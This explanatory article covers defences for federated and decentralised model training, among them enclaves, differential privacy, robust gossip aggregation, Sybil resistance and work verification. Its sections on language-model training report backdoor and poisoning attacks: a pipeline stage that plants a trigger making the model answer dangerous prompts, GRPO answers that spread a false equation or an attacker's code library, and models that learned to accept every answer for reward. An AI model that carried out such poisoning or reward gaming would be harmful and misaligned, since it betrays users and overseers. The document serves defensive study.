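$$1-(1-q)^s$$

To keep the expected share of groups with a malicious member below half, groups can have up to 68 members when 1% of participants are malicious, but only 6 when 10% are. The coordinator should stay well below these limits, since an unlucky draw could still put attackers in most of the groups.

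Larger groups also make attackers harder to spot. Averaging $s$ updates divides one attacker's shift by $s$ but the random noise only by $\sqrt{s}$, so in a group of 100 the shift is ten times smaller relative to the noise than in a single update.

Small groups give weak privacy. If ten hospitals form pairs, a hospital that colludes with the coordinator can subtract its own update from the pair's sum and read its partner's. The coordinator must also never regroup the same updates, because the sums A+B, B+C and A+C together reveal all three updates.

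### Letting trusted hardware read the updates

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Participants send encrypted updates to the enclave, where a program decrypts and combines them and releases only the result. The program can use any method of combining or screening them, including methods that compare updates with each other. Google's newer Gboard system relies on this kind of protection.

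Before sending anything, a participant can ask for an attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the program that the hardware loaded. *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 13 systems, stresses that this establishes little. Somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it does what its operator promises. Participants must also trust the chip's manufacturer and its certificates, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to weaken the hardware's isolation.

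The advantage of enclaves is speed. In the survey's figures, enclaves combined 40 participants' copies of an image model in 2.7 seconds. For another image model and 32 participants, a zero-knowledge proof of correct averaging took 15 minutes to produce and 7.5 minutes to check. An attestation also adds little network traffic. A robust rule would take longer than the averaging in these tests, but running it inside an enclave avoids the extra work of computing on hidden numbers.

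### Valid proofs and false data

None of these proofs detects data poisoning, which leaves the training program unchanged. Rizzini and colleagues point out that this is true even of systems that prove both which dataset a participant used and that the participant trained correctly, because the dataset the participant committed to may already contain poisoned examples.

These systems also prove claims of different strength. A proof that an update is within a size limit doesn't show that the participant did any training, since anyone can make up numbers small enough to pass. A proof of correct training rules out updates that no data could produce, which leaves the attacker only data poisoning. But Lycklama and colleagues found that, under a suitable size limit, model poisoning was only slightly more effective than data poisoning, so proving the training may add little protection beyond the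 limit. It is more useful when strangers' machines are assigned work on known data.

Proving that training was done correctly is also far slower. Rizzini and colleagues cite proofs that take 6 to 22 minutes for a single training step on a medium-sized image model, and a participant may take many steps per round. Of the 13 systems, 10 address correct aggregation and 6 address correct training, some only in part. Only 2 tie an update to a dataset that the participant committed to beforehand. None provides every guarantee in the survey, and none fully prevents one attacker from joining under many names.

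### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any participant can affect the finished model, which also limits poisoning. The coordinator enforces a size limit $S$, known as clipping, and adds random noise to the sum. For any outcome, such as a working backdoor, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{with the participant}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{without it}]+\delta$$

Suppose a backdoor would appear by chance 1% of the time, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 for the whole of training. One attacker can raise this to at most about 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most about 20%. With five, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The protection is strong against one or two attackers but weakens quickly as their number grows, and it fails completely if attackers can evade the clipping. Proofs that an update is within a size limit, such as RoFL's, can enforce clipping on hidden updates.

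The cost in accuracy depends mainly on how many participants share the noise. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ at one in 100,000 for a single round, the noise formula given earlier for FLAME requires a standard deviation of about $4.8S$ in each parameter of the sum. For a million parameters and $n$ participants, the noise in the average update has a length of about

$$\frac{4.8\,S\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}}{n}=\frac{4{,}800\,S}{n}$$

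With 6,500 phones, this noise is about $0.7S$, which is less than the longest update the limit allows. With ten hospitals, it is $480S$, and the model would learn nothing. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 1 over many rounds requires even more noise.

If participants don't trust the coordinator to add the noise, each can add enough to hide its own update. With $n$ participants, the total noise is then $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or about 80 times for 6,500 phones. Malicious participants can also send harmful numbers and call them noise, unless they have to prove that they drew the noise correctly.

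Even when overall accuracy stays high, the model may work less well for people with unusual data. Lycklama and colleagues explain that rare-input backdoors work because models memorise rare examples, and that models need the same ability to learn from honest rare examples. Noise that stops a model from learning a false label for an unusual 7 can also stop it from learning the true one.

### Deciding who may see a single update

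The owner of a system has to decide whether any person or machine may read individual updates. If the coordinator may read them, it can use every rule and screening method described so far, but participants must trust it with whatever their updates reveal. If only an enclave may read them, the same defences are available, but participants must trust the enclave's hardware and program instead.

If nobody may see individual updates, the practical protection is a limit on each update's size, perhaps with a check against public data. The owner can't feasibly use medians, Krum or comparisons between participants, except on group sums, and can't build up a history of each participant's updates. An attacker who stays within the limit can push the model steadily in one direction or plant a backdoor triggered by rare inputs, and nobody can tell which participant did it.

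That trade-off is often acceptable for a large fleet of phones. People have good reason to hide what they type, each phone takes part rarely, and a limit on update size stops the most damaging attacks. The owner should still set aside resources for the proofs that enforce the limit.

When ten hospitals train a model together, one malicious member can take part in every round, which is what a rare-input backdoor needs, and the group is too small for added noise to be useful. The hospitals would do better to let an enclave, or a coordinator bound by contract, read the updates. If their lawyers forbid this, they could publish cryptographic commitments to their updates and keep the originals, so that investigators can demand a particular update after an attack.

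## Protecting networks that have no coordinator

Most of the rules and screening methods described so far need a coordinator that receives every update. In a network without one, each participant combines its own model with those of a few neighbours, usually by a weighted average:

$$w_i^{t+1}=\sum_j a_{ij}\,w_j^{t}$$

Here $w_j^t$ is participant $j$'s model after local training in round $t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight participant $i$ gives it. The weights, including the one for $i$'s own model, add up to one. Models from farther away influence $i$'s model in later rounds, through neighbours of neighbours. This design removes the central machine that everyone had to trust, but each participant has to do the coordinator's job with much less information.

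### What one participant can see

Suppose 5 of 100 participants are malicious, and one honest participant has four neighbours, two of them malicious. Half the models this participant receives come from malicious participants, even though they make up only 5% of the network. If neighbours were assigned at random, about one of the 95 honest participants would have at least two malicious neighbours. An attacker who can choose which participants to compromise can surround a specific participant deliberately.

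Suppose the model has one parameter. The participant's own value is 1.0, its two honest neighbours send 0.9 and 1.1, and its two malicious neighbours each send −11. The average of the five values is −3.8. The median is 0.9, but a third malicious neighbour would let the attackers control it. The participant passes on its resulting value in the next round.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that the harm attackers can do depends on how much weight malicious neighbours have around each honest participant, not on the malicious share of the whole network. One attacker linked to everybody can do more harm than many attackers with few links.

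An attacker can also send different models to different neighbours. It might push a parameter up in one neighbour's model and down in another's, so that the two models diverge even though each neighbour receives plausible values. Neither neighbour can notice this unless they compare what they received.

### Using one's own model as the reference

An honest participant can at least trust its own model. ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, is centred clipping with that model at the centre:

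$$w_i^{t+1}=\sum_j a_{ij}\left(w_i^t+(w_j^t-w_i^t)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau_i}{\lVert w_j^t-w_i^t\rVert}\right)\right)$$

With a radius $\tau_i$ of 0.2 and equal weights, each −11 in the example counts as 0.8, and the result is 0.92 instead of −3.8.

The ideal radius depends on how far away the honest neighbours' models are, which a participant can't calculate without knowing who is honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, criticise the method for needing this information. A practical rule, also from He and colleagues, sets the radius from the distances to the closest neighbours, and it worked well in their tests.

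BALANCE, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, rejects distant models instead of shortening the distance. Participant $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model only if

$$\lVert w_i^t-w_j^t\rVert\le r\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\lVert w_i^t\rVert$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds. It then averages the accepted models, a set written here as $S_i$, and mixes the result with its own:

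$$w_i^{t+1}=\alpha\,w_i^t+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}w_j^t$$

The default settings are $r=0.3$, $\kappa=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. In the example, the participant accepts values within 0.3 of its own at the start and within 0.11 at the end. It rejects −11 and stays at 1.0. But if both attackers send 0.7 in an early round, the participant accepts both values and moves to 0.925. Near the end, the attackers can send 0.89 and move it to about 0.97, so a steady bias remains possible.

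Fang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 participants, each linked to ten others. Four of the 20 were malicious. The table gives the highest error rate among the honest participants. A participant who trained alone had an error rate of 29%.

| Rule | No attack | Random numbers | Attack designed against the trimmed mean | Attack designed against BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
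| Median | 14% | 15% | 63% | 66% |
| ClippedGossip | 10% | 11% | 91% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

The theoretical guarantee for BALANCE is weaker than these results. Its proof assumes that all participants' data come from the same source, and its error bound doesn't shrink as more honest participants join. The proof therefore limits the harm from neighbours but doesn't show that a participant benefits from using their updates. The experiments do show a benefit, even when data differ between participants.

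BALANCE also requires participants to download even the models they reject, because the similarity test needs a neighbour's full model (*Screen Before You Fetch*, 2025).

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, tested how much damage inconsistent messages can do. They put one attacker among nine participants who were using ClippedGossip to learn to recognise handwritten digits. By sending each neighbour a different model, the attacker cut average accuracy from 84–87% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing. A second attack targeted a single participant and cut its accuracy to 9–15%. The attacker in these tests could read every message in the network, which a real one usually couldn't. But Raynal and colleagues argue that seeing neighbours' models and answering each one differently always gives an attacker more power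 than it would have under a central server.

### How well the honest participants are connected

Both defences need the honest participants to form one connected network after the malicious ones are removed. He and colleagues measure how well connected this honest network is by its spectral gap $\gamma$. One round of plain averaging among honest participants shrinks their disagreement to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous size. The gap is 0 if the honest network is in separate pieces and 1 if every honest participant is linked to every other with equal weight.

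For ClippedGossip, the guarantee allows the average squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at the best model, to stay at a level proportional to

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

however long training lasts. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that malicious neighbours have around any honest participant, and $\zeta^2$ is heterogeneity, as before. The guarantee also requires $\delta_{\max}$ to be no larger than the order of $\gamma^2$. In a network of nine, a single attacker may well exceed that, which could explain why ClippedGossip failed in the tests by Raynal and colleagues.

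If a network is poorly connected, it can be impossible for honest participants to compute the correct average of their values. Suppose one honest link joins groups A and B, and one malicious participant has a link to each group. Everyone in A holds the value 0. In one case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to speak for another group that holds 1. In the other case, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker pretends to speak for a group that holds 0. A receives the same messages in both cases, so its members cannot tell whether the correct average is 0 or 0.5.

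Gaucher and colleagues give a limit for networks of any shape. If all links have equal weight, an honest participant can have at most $b$ malicious neighbours, where

$$2b<\mu_2$$

and $\mu_2$, the algebraic connectivity, measures how hard the honest network is to split. Beyond this limit, no method can work on every network with that connectivity. Ten honest participants who are all linked to each other have a $\mu_2$ of 10, so they can tolerate four malicious neighbours each but not five, which would be a third of the total. Ten honest participants in a ring have a $\mu_2$ of about 0.38, too low to guarantee protection against even one.

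Adding links at random is an easy way to make a network more robust. In a test by He and colleagues on two groups joined by a single link, one extra link raised $\gamma$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which makes the error term above about 3.4 times smaller for the same malicious weight. Poor connectivity also matters when nobody is attacking. When one group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, the trimmed mean and geometric median reached only 50% accuracy because they discarded the one model that arrived from the other group. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging.

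Some systems let participants choose neighbours whose models resemble their own, which speeds up learning but can split the network into clusters. *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives each participant some randomly chosen neighbours as well. This keeps the clusters connected and makes it harder for an attacker to influence the choice of neighbours.

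### Which participants the attacker compromises

In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) reran BALANCE on two of its original 20-participant networks and changed only which four participants were malicious. They chose the four based on the total weight that would flow from them to honest participants over the whole run, directly or through others. A backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% in a randomly linked network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring.

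These figures don't show that BALANCE fails at its default settings, because Gabrielli and Tolomei changed those settings. Their threshold was five times looser at the start and eight times looser at the end, and they gave each participant's own model a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The proof also doesn't cover the ring, because any two malicious participants who aren't next to each other split it in two. But a test with one arbitrary placement is weak evidence about the worst case.

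The shape of the network affects how much an attacker gains by choosing which participants to compromise. With plain averaging and 5 malicious participants out of 50, a network with a small, well-connected core had a backdoor success rate of 17% when the attackers were placed at random and 61% when they were placed well. In a network where everyone had a similar number of links, the rates were 41% and at most 46%. Distributing links evenly therefore reduces the worst case, but it helps an attacker who compromises participants at random.

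A defender can run the same calculation to find the participants that most need protection, but only with a reliable map of the network's links. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) points out that most defences assume the map is already known, and that recovering it exactly when some participants lie requires a very well-connected network.

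### An experiment with vehicles

The October 2025 study by Demir and colleagues, whose backdoor results appear earlier, also tested a simpler attack, in which the attacker relabelled malicious messages as harmless in the training data of the best-connected vehicles. The study simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of them with data, whose links changed as they moved. The vehicles held 64,779 messages in total and trained for 201 rounds by plain averaging.

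When the attacker relabelled all the malicious messages on 25 vehicles, the shared detectors missed 55% of attacks. They missed 67% with 47 vehicles and 85% with 70. (The paper prints 81% for 47 vehicles, but the probabilities in that row add up correctly only if two entries are swapped, which gives 67%.) A single vehicle that trained alone on clean data missed 23%, and one whose malicious messages had all been relabelled missed every attack.

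Choosing vehicles by cluster size or by how long they stayed connected gave results within about 3 points of these. The paper calls the best-connected vehicles the most damaging targets, but that conclusion seems to depend on the swapped entries. The paper also doesn't compare these vehicles with randomly chosen ones, so it doesn't show whether position mattered.

The study's defences clean each vehicle's own training data. One groups similar messages and looks for any labelled harmless among the malicious ones. It caught 78% of the altered labels but also flagged 27% of the genuine ones. Cleaning helps an honest vehicle with contaminated data, but a malicious vehicle can skip it, and the study includes no check on the models that neighbours send.

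### Fake neighbours

Agreement among three neighbours is good evidence only if they are three separate parties. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions such as everyone having equal resources. Posing as many defeats any defence that counts participants, including a median or a majority vote. In a neighbour network, the fake participants also need links to honest ones, so limiting how many newcomers each participant accepts as neighbours gives some protection.

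The most reliable defence is admission control, in which an authority checks each applicant and issues a credential. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the checks usually have to be manual or in person, which is expensive for a large network, and that the authority must also revoke stolen credentials. The cost is modest for hospitals, which already have licences.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested admission control with ten simulated hospitals that predicted deaths from patient records. Their system has a coordinator, but networks without one must also decide whom to admit. When half the participants were fakes trained on real records with reversed labels, every robust rule they tested failed. Requiring credentials kept accuracy at its normal level even when fakes made up 60%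 of those trying to take part. Credentials did not protect against genuine hospitals that reversed their own labels, but combining credentials with a median withstood both attacks.

If a network requires a $100 deposit for each identity, an attacker needs $9,500 to match 95 honest participants with fake identities, and gets it back if nobody catches the fakes. The honest participants have to lock up the same amount in total. Taking a deposit away also requires good evidence of an attack. In the earlier screening example, about five in six flagged participants were honest, so taking deposits automatically would mostly punish honest ones.

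Proof of resources makes participants solve computational puzzles, which normally costs honest participants computing power all the time. Gupta, Saia and Young (2019), in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, reduce this cost. If honest participants join at rate $J$ and the attacker spends at rate $T$, honest participants together spend at a rate of the order of

$$J+\sqrt{T(J+1)}$$

During a heavy attack, an attacker who spends 100 times as much as before forces honest participants to spend only about 10 times as much. The method keeps fakes below half of all identities if the attacker has at most one eighteenth of the computing power. That is weak protection for a participant with four neighbours, because if nearly half the network were fake, about two thirds of such participants would have at least two fake neighbours.

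Reputation systems give more weight to participants with a good record. They take little computation to run, but honest newcomers start with no influence, and a patient attacker can behave well until it has enough reputation to do damage.

### What a blockchain record adds

A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly alter. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, each hospital records a digest of its update on the ledger. The digest is a short code that changes if any number in the update changes. The full update is sent separately, so the cost of the record doesn't depend on the size of the model. The ledger checks added about 1% to training time on a local test machine. Fees made training impractical on a public blockchain's main network, but lower fees made it affordable on a layer built on top of that network.

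The record shows who committed to which update, which helps investigators after an attack. It could also help expose participants who send different models to different neighbours. If every participant had to publish one digest per round, a neighbour who received a different model would see that it didn't match the digest.

A poisoned update has just as valid a digest as an honest one. Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) note in *FIDELIS* that earlier blockchain systems used penalties or reputation to discourage harmful updates without specifying how to detect them. In their system, every participant tests every update with an anomaly detector and votes on whether to include it. This works only if most voters are honest, so the system needs admission control to keep fake participants from voting.

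## Protecting language-model training on machines owned by strangers

In September 2025, Pluralis opened the training of its 7.5-billion-parameter language model to the public. The operator of an open run may know a participant only as an account name, whereas a hospital consortium knows its members. Some projects also pay participants, which gives people who don't care about the model a reason to cheat. In Pluralis's example, a participant's machine sends random gradients, which take less work to produce than real ones. A saboteur might instead do nearly all of the work properly and alter a small part, which checks for idle machines can easily miss.

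### Who can join, and what they control

Projects that train language models over the internet differ in how much they let strangers do.

| Run | Parameters | What each participant trained | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | The whole model | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | The whole model | Approved participants |
| Node0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | One group of layers | Anyone, after a software check |
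| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | The whole model | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | One group of layers | Anyone whose machine passed several checks |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | One group of layers | Only machines the project had rented |

A training run that anyone can join may still have few participants. Covenant-72B had about 20, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026). In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of the required hardware at about $50 an hour. At that price, an attacker could rent one machine for a day for about $1,200 and supply about a twentieth of that day's training, as long as the validator kept selecting the attacker's updates.

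Splitting the model into stages makes joining much cheaper for both volunteers and attackers. Orion-100B had 16 stages with three copies of each, running on 48 GPUs that cost as little as $1.25 an hour apiece. If strangers could join a similar run, an attacker could control a third of the copies of one stage with one GPU, for $30 a day.

Machines joined the Pluralis-8B training run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. At one point in the run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company's own machines supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. The run is good evidence that strangers' machines can come and go without disrupting training, but weak evidence about what happens when they supply most of the computing power.

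Cruz describes one real attack. In June 2025, the project behind Orion launched an open run of a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. The run "fell over almost immediately" through a combination of overload and adversarial attacks. Cruz doesn't explain what the attackers did or how much of the failure they caused. The developers went back to a model a tenth of the size, and a year later they kept outsiders away from Orion-100B. The best detailed evidence of what a saboteur could achieve comes from experiments.

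### A backdoor in one group of layers

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by layers into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. An attacker who held only the second stage tried to make the finished model answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. The attacker saw only the activations that passed through its stage, never the text of a prompt or an answer. Several of the researchers work at Gensyn, which builds software for decentralised training.

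Before the run, the attacker used the public base model to prepare a backdoored version of its own layers. During the run, it did its normal work while gradually blending the prepared change into its stage.

The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of dangerous prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 20% without an attack. The 20% arose because fine-tuning on finance had weakened the model's safety training a little. The error on held-out finance data was almost the same with and without the attack, so an operator monitoring only that error would have seen nothing wrong. After a further round of safety training, the trigger still worked on about 60% of dangerous prompts. When the attacker added the whole change at once instead of gradually, the held-out error jumped and safety training later erased the backdoor.

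Krum, the median and FoolsGold can't help here, because they compare several updates to the same parameters. In this experiment only one machine held each stage, and it changed its own layers and passed on activations without ever sending an update. The distance between two stages isn't meaningful, because they hold different parameters that do different jobs. A neighbouring machine can't tell what activations it should have received unless it has an untampered copy of the attacker's layers.

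Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model, one dataset and one position in the pipeline, and the only defence they tested was the later safety training. The attacker also needed to know the base model and which layers it would hold. This is realistic for fine-tuning, which usually starts from a published model, but much less realistic for a run like Pluralis-8B, which trains from scratch and so has no finished base model on which the attacker could prepare the change.

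Agora also differs in keeping several copies of each stage, which an operator could compare. Currently, the machines holding a stage average 5% of its parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. If ten equally busy machines hold a stage and one is malicious, averaging cuts the malicious machine's change to a tenth, but the attacker can keep adding more. A median or trimmed mean would limit this better, but the copies drift apart between averages, so an attacker could disguise some changes as normal drift.

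An operator could also send the same activations to two machines that hold the same stage and compare the results. This would have been convenient in Pluralis-8B, where central machines called trainers carried every activation from one stage to the next. In the 13-billion-parameter run that Pluralis completed in September 2026, participants exchanged activations directly, so there was no longer an obvious place to make the comparison.

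### Bad text that earns full marks

In the kind of reinforcement learning used for INTELLECT-2, contributors send text instead of parameters. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a version with no central trainer, in which each participant trains its own copy of a model on everybody's answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), collects several answers to the same problem and scores each one against the rest:

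$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every word of the answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a group contains 12 answers to an arithmetic problem. Four are right and earn 1, and the other eight earn 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each right answer scores about +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. The automatic reward checks only the final result and the format, so a right answer that opens with an advertising slogan still scores +1.41, and the model learns the slogan along with the arithmetic.

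Blagoev and colleagues tried this with four participants, one of them malicious, training models of 1.5 billion parameters. Within 20 rounds, the attacker could get its content into more than 60% of the honest models' answers. Over 100 rounds, the results depended on what content the attacker was planting.

| Planted content | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers after about 40 rounds |
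| The false equation 2 + 2 = 5 | Success levelled off at around 90% |
| Use of a code library the attacker might control | In more than half of programs |
| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than doubled in length |

The code library is probably the most dangerous of these, because its owner could leave it harmless during training and add malicious code after people started using the model.

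The attack's success depends partly on how the participants divide up the problems. When all of them answer the same problems, poisoned answers compete with honest ones in the same group, and the attack failed once the malicious share was very low. When each participant chooses its own problems, the attacker supplies every answer in a group, and lowering the malicious share barely reduced the attack's success. A coordinator should therefore assign the problems and mix several participants' answers in each group.

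Better models among honest participants also help defend against attacks. If 10 of the 12 answers are right, each right answer scores only +0.45, and if all 12 are right, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from them. Blagoev and colleagues found that most of their attacks took longer on models of 3 billion parameters, which solve more problems. But withholding the correct answers from participants didn't weaken the phrase attack, because attackers could guess them from the model's most common answers.

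Robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual updates, but rejecting answers with unusual rewards in the same way would harm training. Most answers are wrong early in training, so those with unusual rewards are the correct ones the model needs to learn from.

### Two ways to filter the text

Blagoev and colleagues tested two filters. The first is a probability check for systems where everyone has the same model. Each participant runs an incoming answer through its own copy and rejects the answer if any token (roughly, a word) is not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. The check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library. It did not stop the false equation, because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". According to Gensyn's blog post of the same name, *Hail to the Thief*, the check detects roughly 20% of false equations. It also did nothing against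 overlong answers, which the attacker had taken from the model itself.

The other filter uses a separate language model to judge each answer and sets the reward to zero if the judgment is bad. It works even when participants train different models. The main judge had 14 billion parameters and wrote out its criticisms before deciding. In training runs, it completely stopped the phrase and the code library. The false equation spread until about round 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Overlong answers got through again, and only a fixed limit on length would contain them.

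A separate test measured how many answers various judges accepted.

| Judge | Answers with the false equation | Answers with the phrase | Good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with written criticism | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, with written criticism | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 32 billion parameters, with written criticism | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

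The main judge detected more than 96% of both kinds of poisoned answer but rejected a quarter of the good ones. Suppose 25 of 100 answers carry the phrase and the other 75 are good. The judge would reject about 24 poisoned answers and 19 good ones, so its precision, the share of rejected answers that are poisoned, would be 56%. If only five of the 100 were poisoned, precision would fall to about 17%. Rejected answers receive no reward, so training treats the rejected good answers as mistakes. The largest judge accepted nearly all good answers but missed over a third of those carrying the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on the mathematics and ignored irrelevant additions.

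They also let the models in training judge answers themselves, but this failed. The models gained rewards by accepting answers and got none for judging correctly, so they learned to accept everything.

None of the attackers in these tests knew about the filters. An attacker who did could include text in its answer meant to manipulate the judge. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it.

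### Scoring what an update does

When participants train the whole model, as in Covenant-72B, the operator can measure whether each update is useful. The validator that Lidin and colleagues describe takes a small batch of text $D$ and calculates how much participant $k$'s update reduces the model's error:

$$s_k=\ell(w,D)-\ell(w+\Delta_k,D)$$

The validator scores only some participants in each round but keeps a running ranking of all of them. It assigns each participant its own portion of the training text and checks whether the participant's update helps more with that portion or with other text. An update that helps more with other text gets a negative score, because its sender has probably copied someone else's work. The validator also rescales updates relative to their median length.

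This is a sensible defence against idle participants, copying and crude sabotage. It can't rule out a backdoor, because backdoors leave ordinary accuracy intact. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run that used the same scoring system and paid participants in proportion to how useful their updates were, so a careful saboteur would have been paid too. *Ghost in the Cloud* shows that a single participant can undermine a language model's safety training while passing checks on the model's usefulness and its answers to harmful questions.

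Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, compare updates with each other instead. The coordinator represents each update as a point in a network whose links can join more than two points. It then repeatedly combines information along those links to find updates that don't fit with the rest or with earlier versions of the model. This is the "message passing" in the title, and participants don't exchange messages. The method is meant for fine-tuning in which participants send small add-on matrices and leave the original model unchanged.

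In tests on sorting news articles and questions by topic, it raised accuracy by 1.21% over existing defences and made the model's answers less erratic. These gains in ordinary performance don't show whether a hidden trigger would survive. Like other screening methods, it needs comparable updates from several participants, so it would not have helped against the attack on a single stage.

### Repeating a sample of the work

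A more direct check is to repeat some of a participant's work on a trusted machine and see whether the results match. If the operator checks each step with probability $c$, the chance of catching a participant who cheats on $k$ steps is

$$1-(1-c)^k$$

With 5% of steps checked and 60 dishonest steps, this is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. Fewer dishonest steps are much harder to catch.

| Dishonest steps | Caught if 5% are checked | Caught if 20% are checked |
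|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 60 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

A participant that fakes its work to save money will cheat on thousands of steps, so it will almost certainly get caught. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues altered the stage only about ten times, so checking 5% of steps would probably miss it. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten alterations, the operator would have to check about 26% of steps.

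A deposit makes random checks more effective against people who are in it for the money. If faking a step saves an amount $g$, and the operator keeps a deposit $D$ when it catches a fake, then with 5% of steps checked the cheat loses on average once

$$0.05\,D>0.95\,g$$

so the deposit has to be more than 19 times the saving. This won't deter an attacker who is willing to pay for a backdoor.

The figures in the table hold only if participants cannot predict which steps the operator will check, and if each check starts from a trustworthy record of the participant's parameters. If the operator asks a participant for its current layers, the participant can send the ones it has altered, and the repeated calculation will still match. One remedy is for each machine to publish a digest of its parameters after every step, so that the end of one step must match the start of the next.

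The checker needs those parameters, the optimiser's stored values and the same input. In Node0, a machine joining the run had to download 2.4 gigabytes for its stage, which takes more than three minutes at 100 megabits per second. Transferring that much data to check a single step is inefficient, so the operator would do better to check short runs of consecutive steps or keep its own copy of each stage.

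In the reinforcement-learning system described in Templar Research's *grail-v0*, a validator checks answers one time window after participants produce them, while the model is already learning from them. Templar Research relies on penalties to keep participants honest. Penalties may deter people who want to be paid again, but they don't remove what the model learned before the check.

A matching result shows only that the participant did the assigned calculation correctly, so this check can't detect poisoned documents in the public training text, like those Souly and colleagues studied.

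### Making honest results match exactly

Two honest machines can get different answers to the same calculation. Different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order can change the result because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000 after rounding, and then adding 100,000,000 gives 0.

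An operator can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough, but an attacker can then make changes within the tolerance at every step. These changes can add up over many steps, as with the shifts of half a standard deviation described earlier.

The alternative is to make every machine do the operations in the same order. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) describes RepOps, Gensyn's software library that does this. Any difference between two results is then evidence of a fault or of cheating. Fixing the order probably makes the computation somewhat slower, since GPUs normally use whatever order is fastest.

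Exact arithmetic would be especially useful for checking shared text. A language model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If participants use the same model, arithmetic and seed, one can regenerate another's answer and reject it if any word differs. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to be a perfect defence when all models are identical, but they didn't build it.

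The coordinator would have to assign the seeds. If participants could choose their own, an attacker could try many and submit the longest correct answer, which would pass the check. The method also can't work when participants train different models, unless the checker keeps a copy of each.

### Settling disputes and fingerprinting answers

Verde, a protocol that Gensyn researchers published in 2025, uses exact arithmetic to avoid repeating a whole job on a trusted machine. Two or more participants do the same work. If their final results agree, the operator accepts them. If not, a referee compares their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a job of a million steps, the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find the first step where the results differ. The referee then redoes only a tiny part of the calculation to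 see who was wrong.

This protects the operator as long as at least one of the participants doing the job is honest. If one attacker controls all of them, they can submit the same false result and no dispute will arise. If an attacker controls 10% of the machines and partners are chosen at random, about 1% of pairs would be entirely malicious. An attacker who registers many fake participants could raise that share. Running every job twice also halves the useful training, so the operator may prefer to duplicate only a random sample of jobs.

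TOPLOC, which INTELLECT-2 uses, checks generated text rather than training steps. As a contributor's model generates an answer, TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of the model's largest activations. A checker then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the answer word by word. TOPLOC is good at detecting contributors who use a smaller model to save money.

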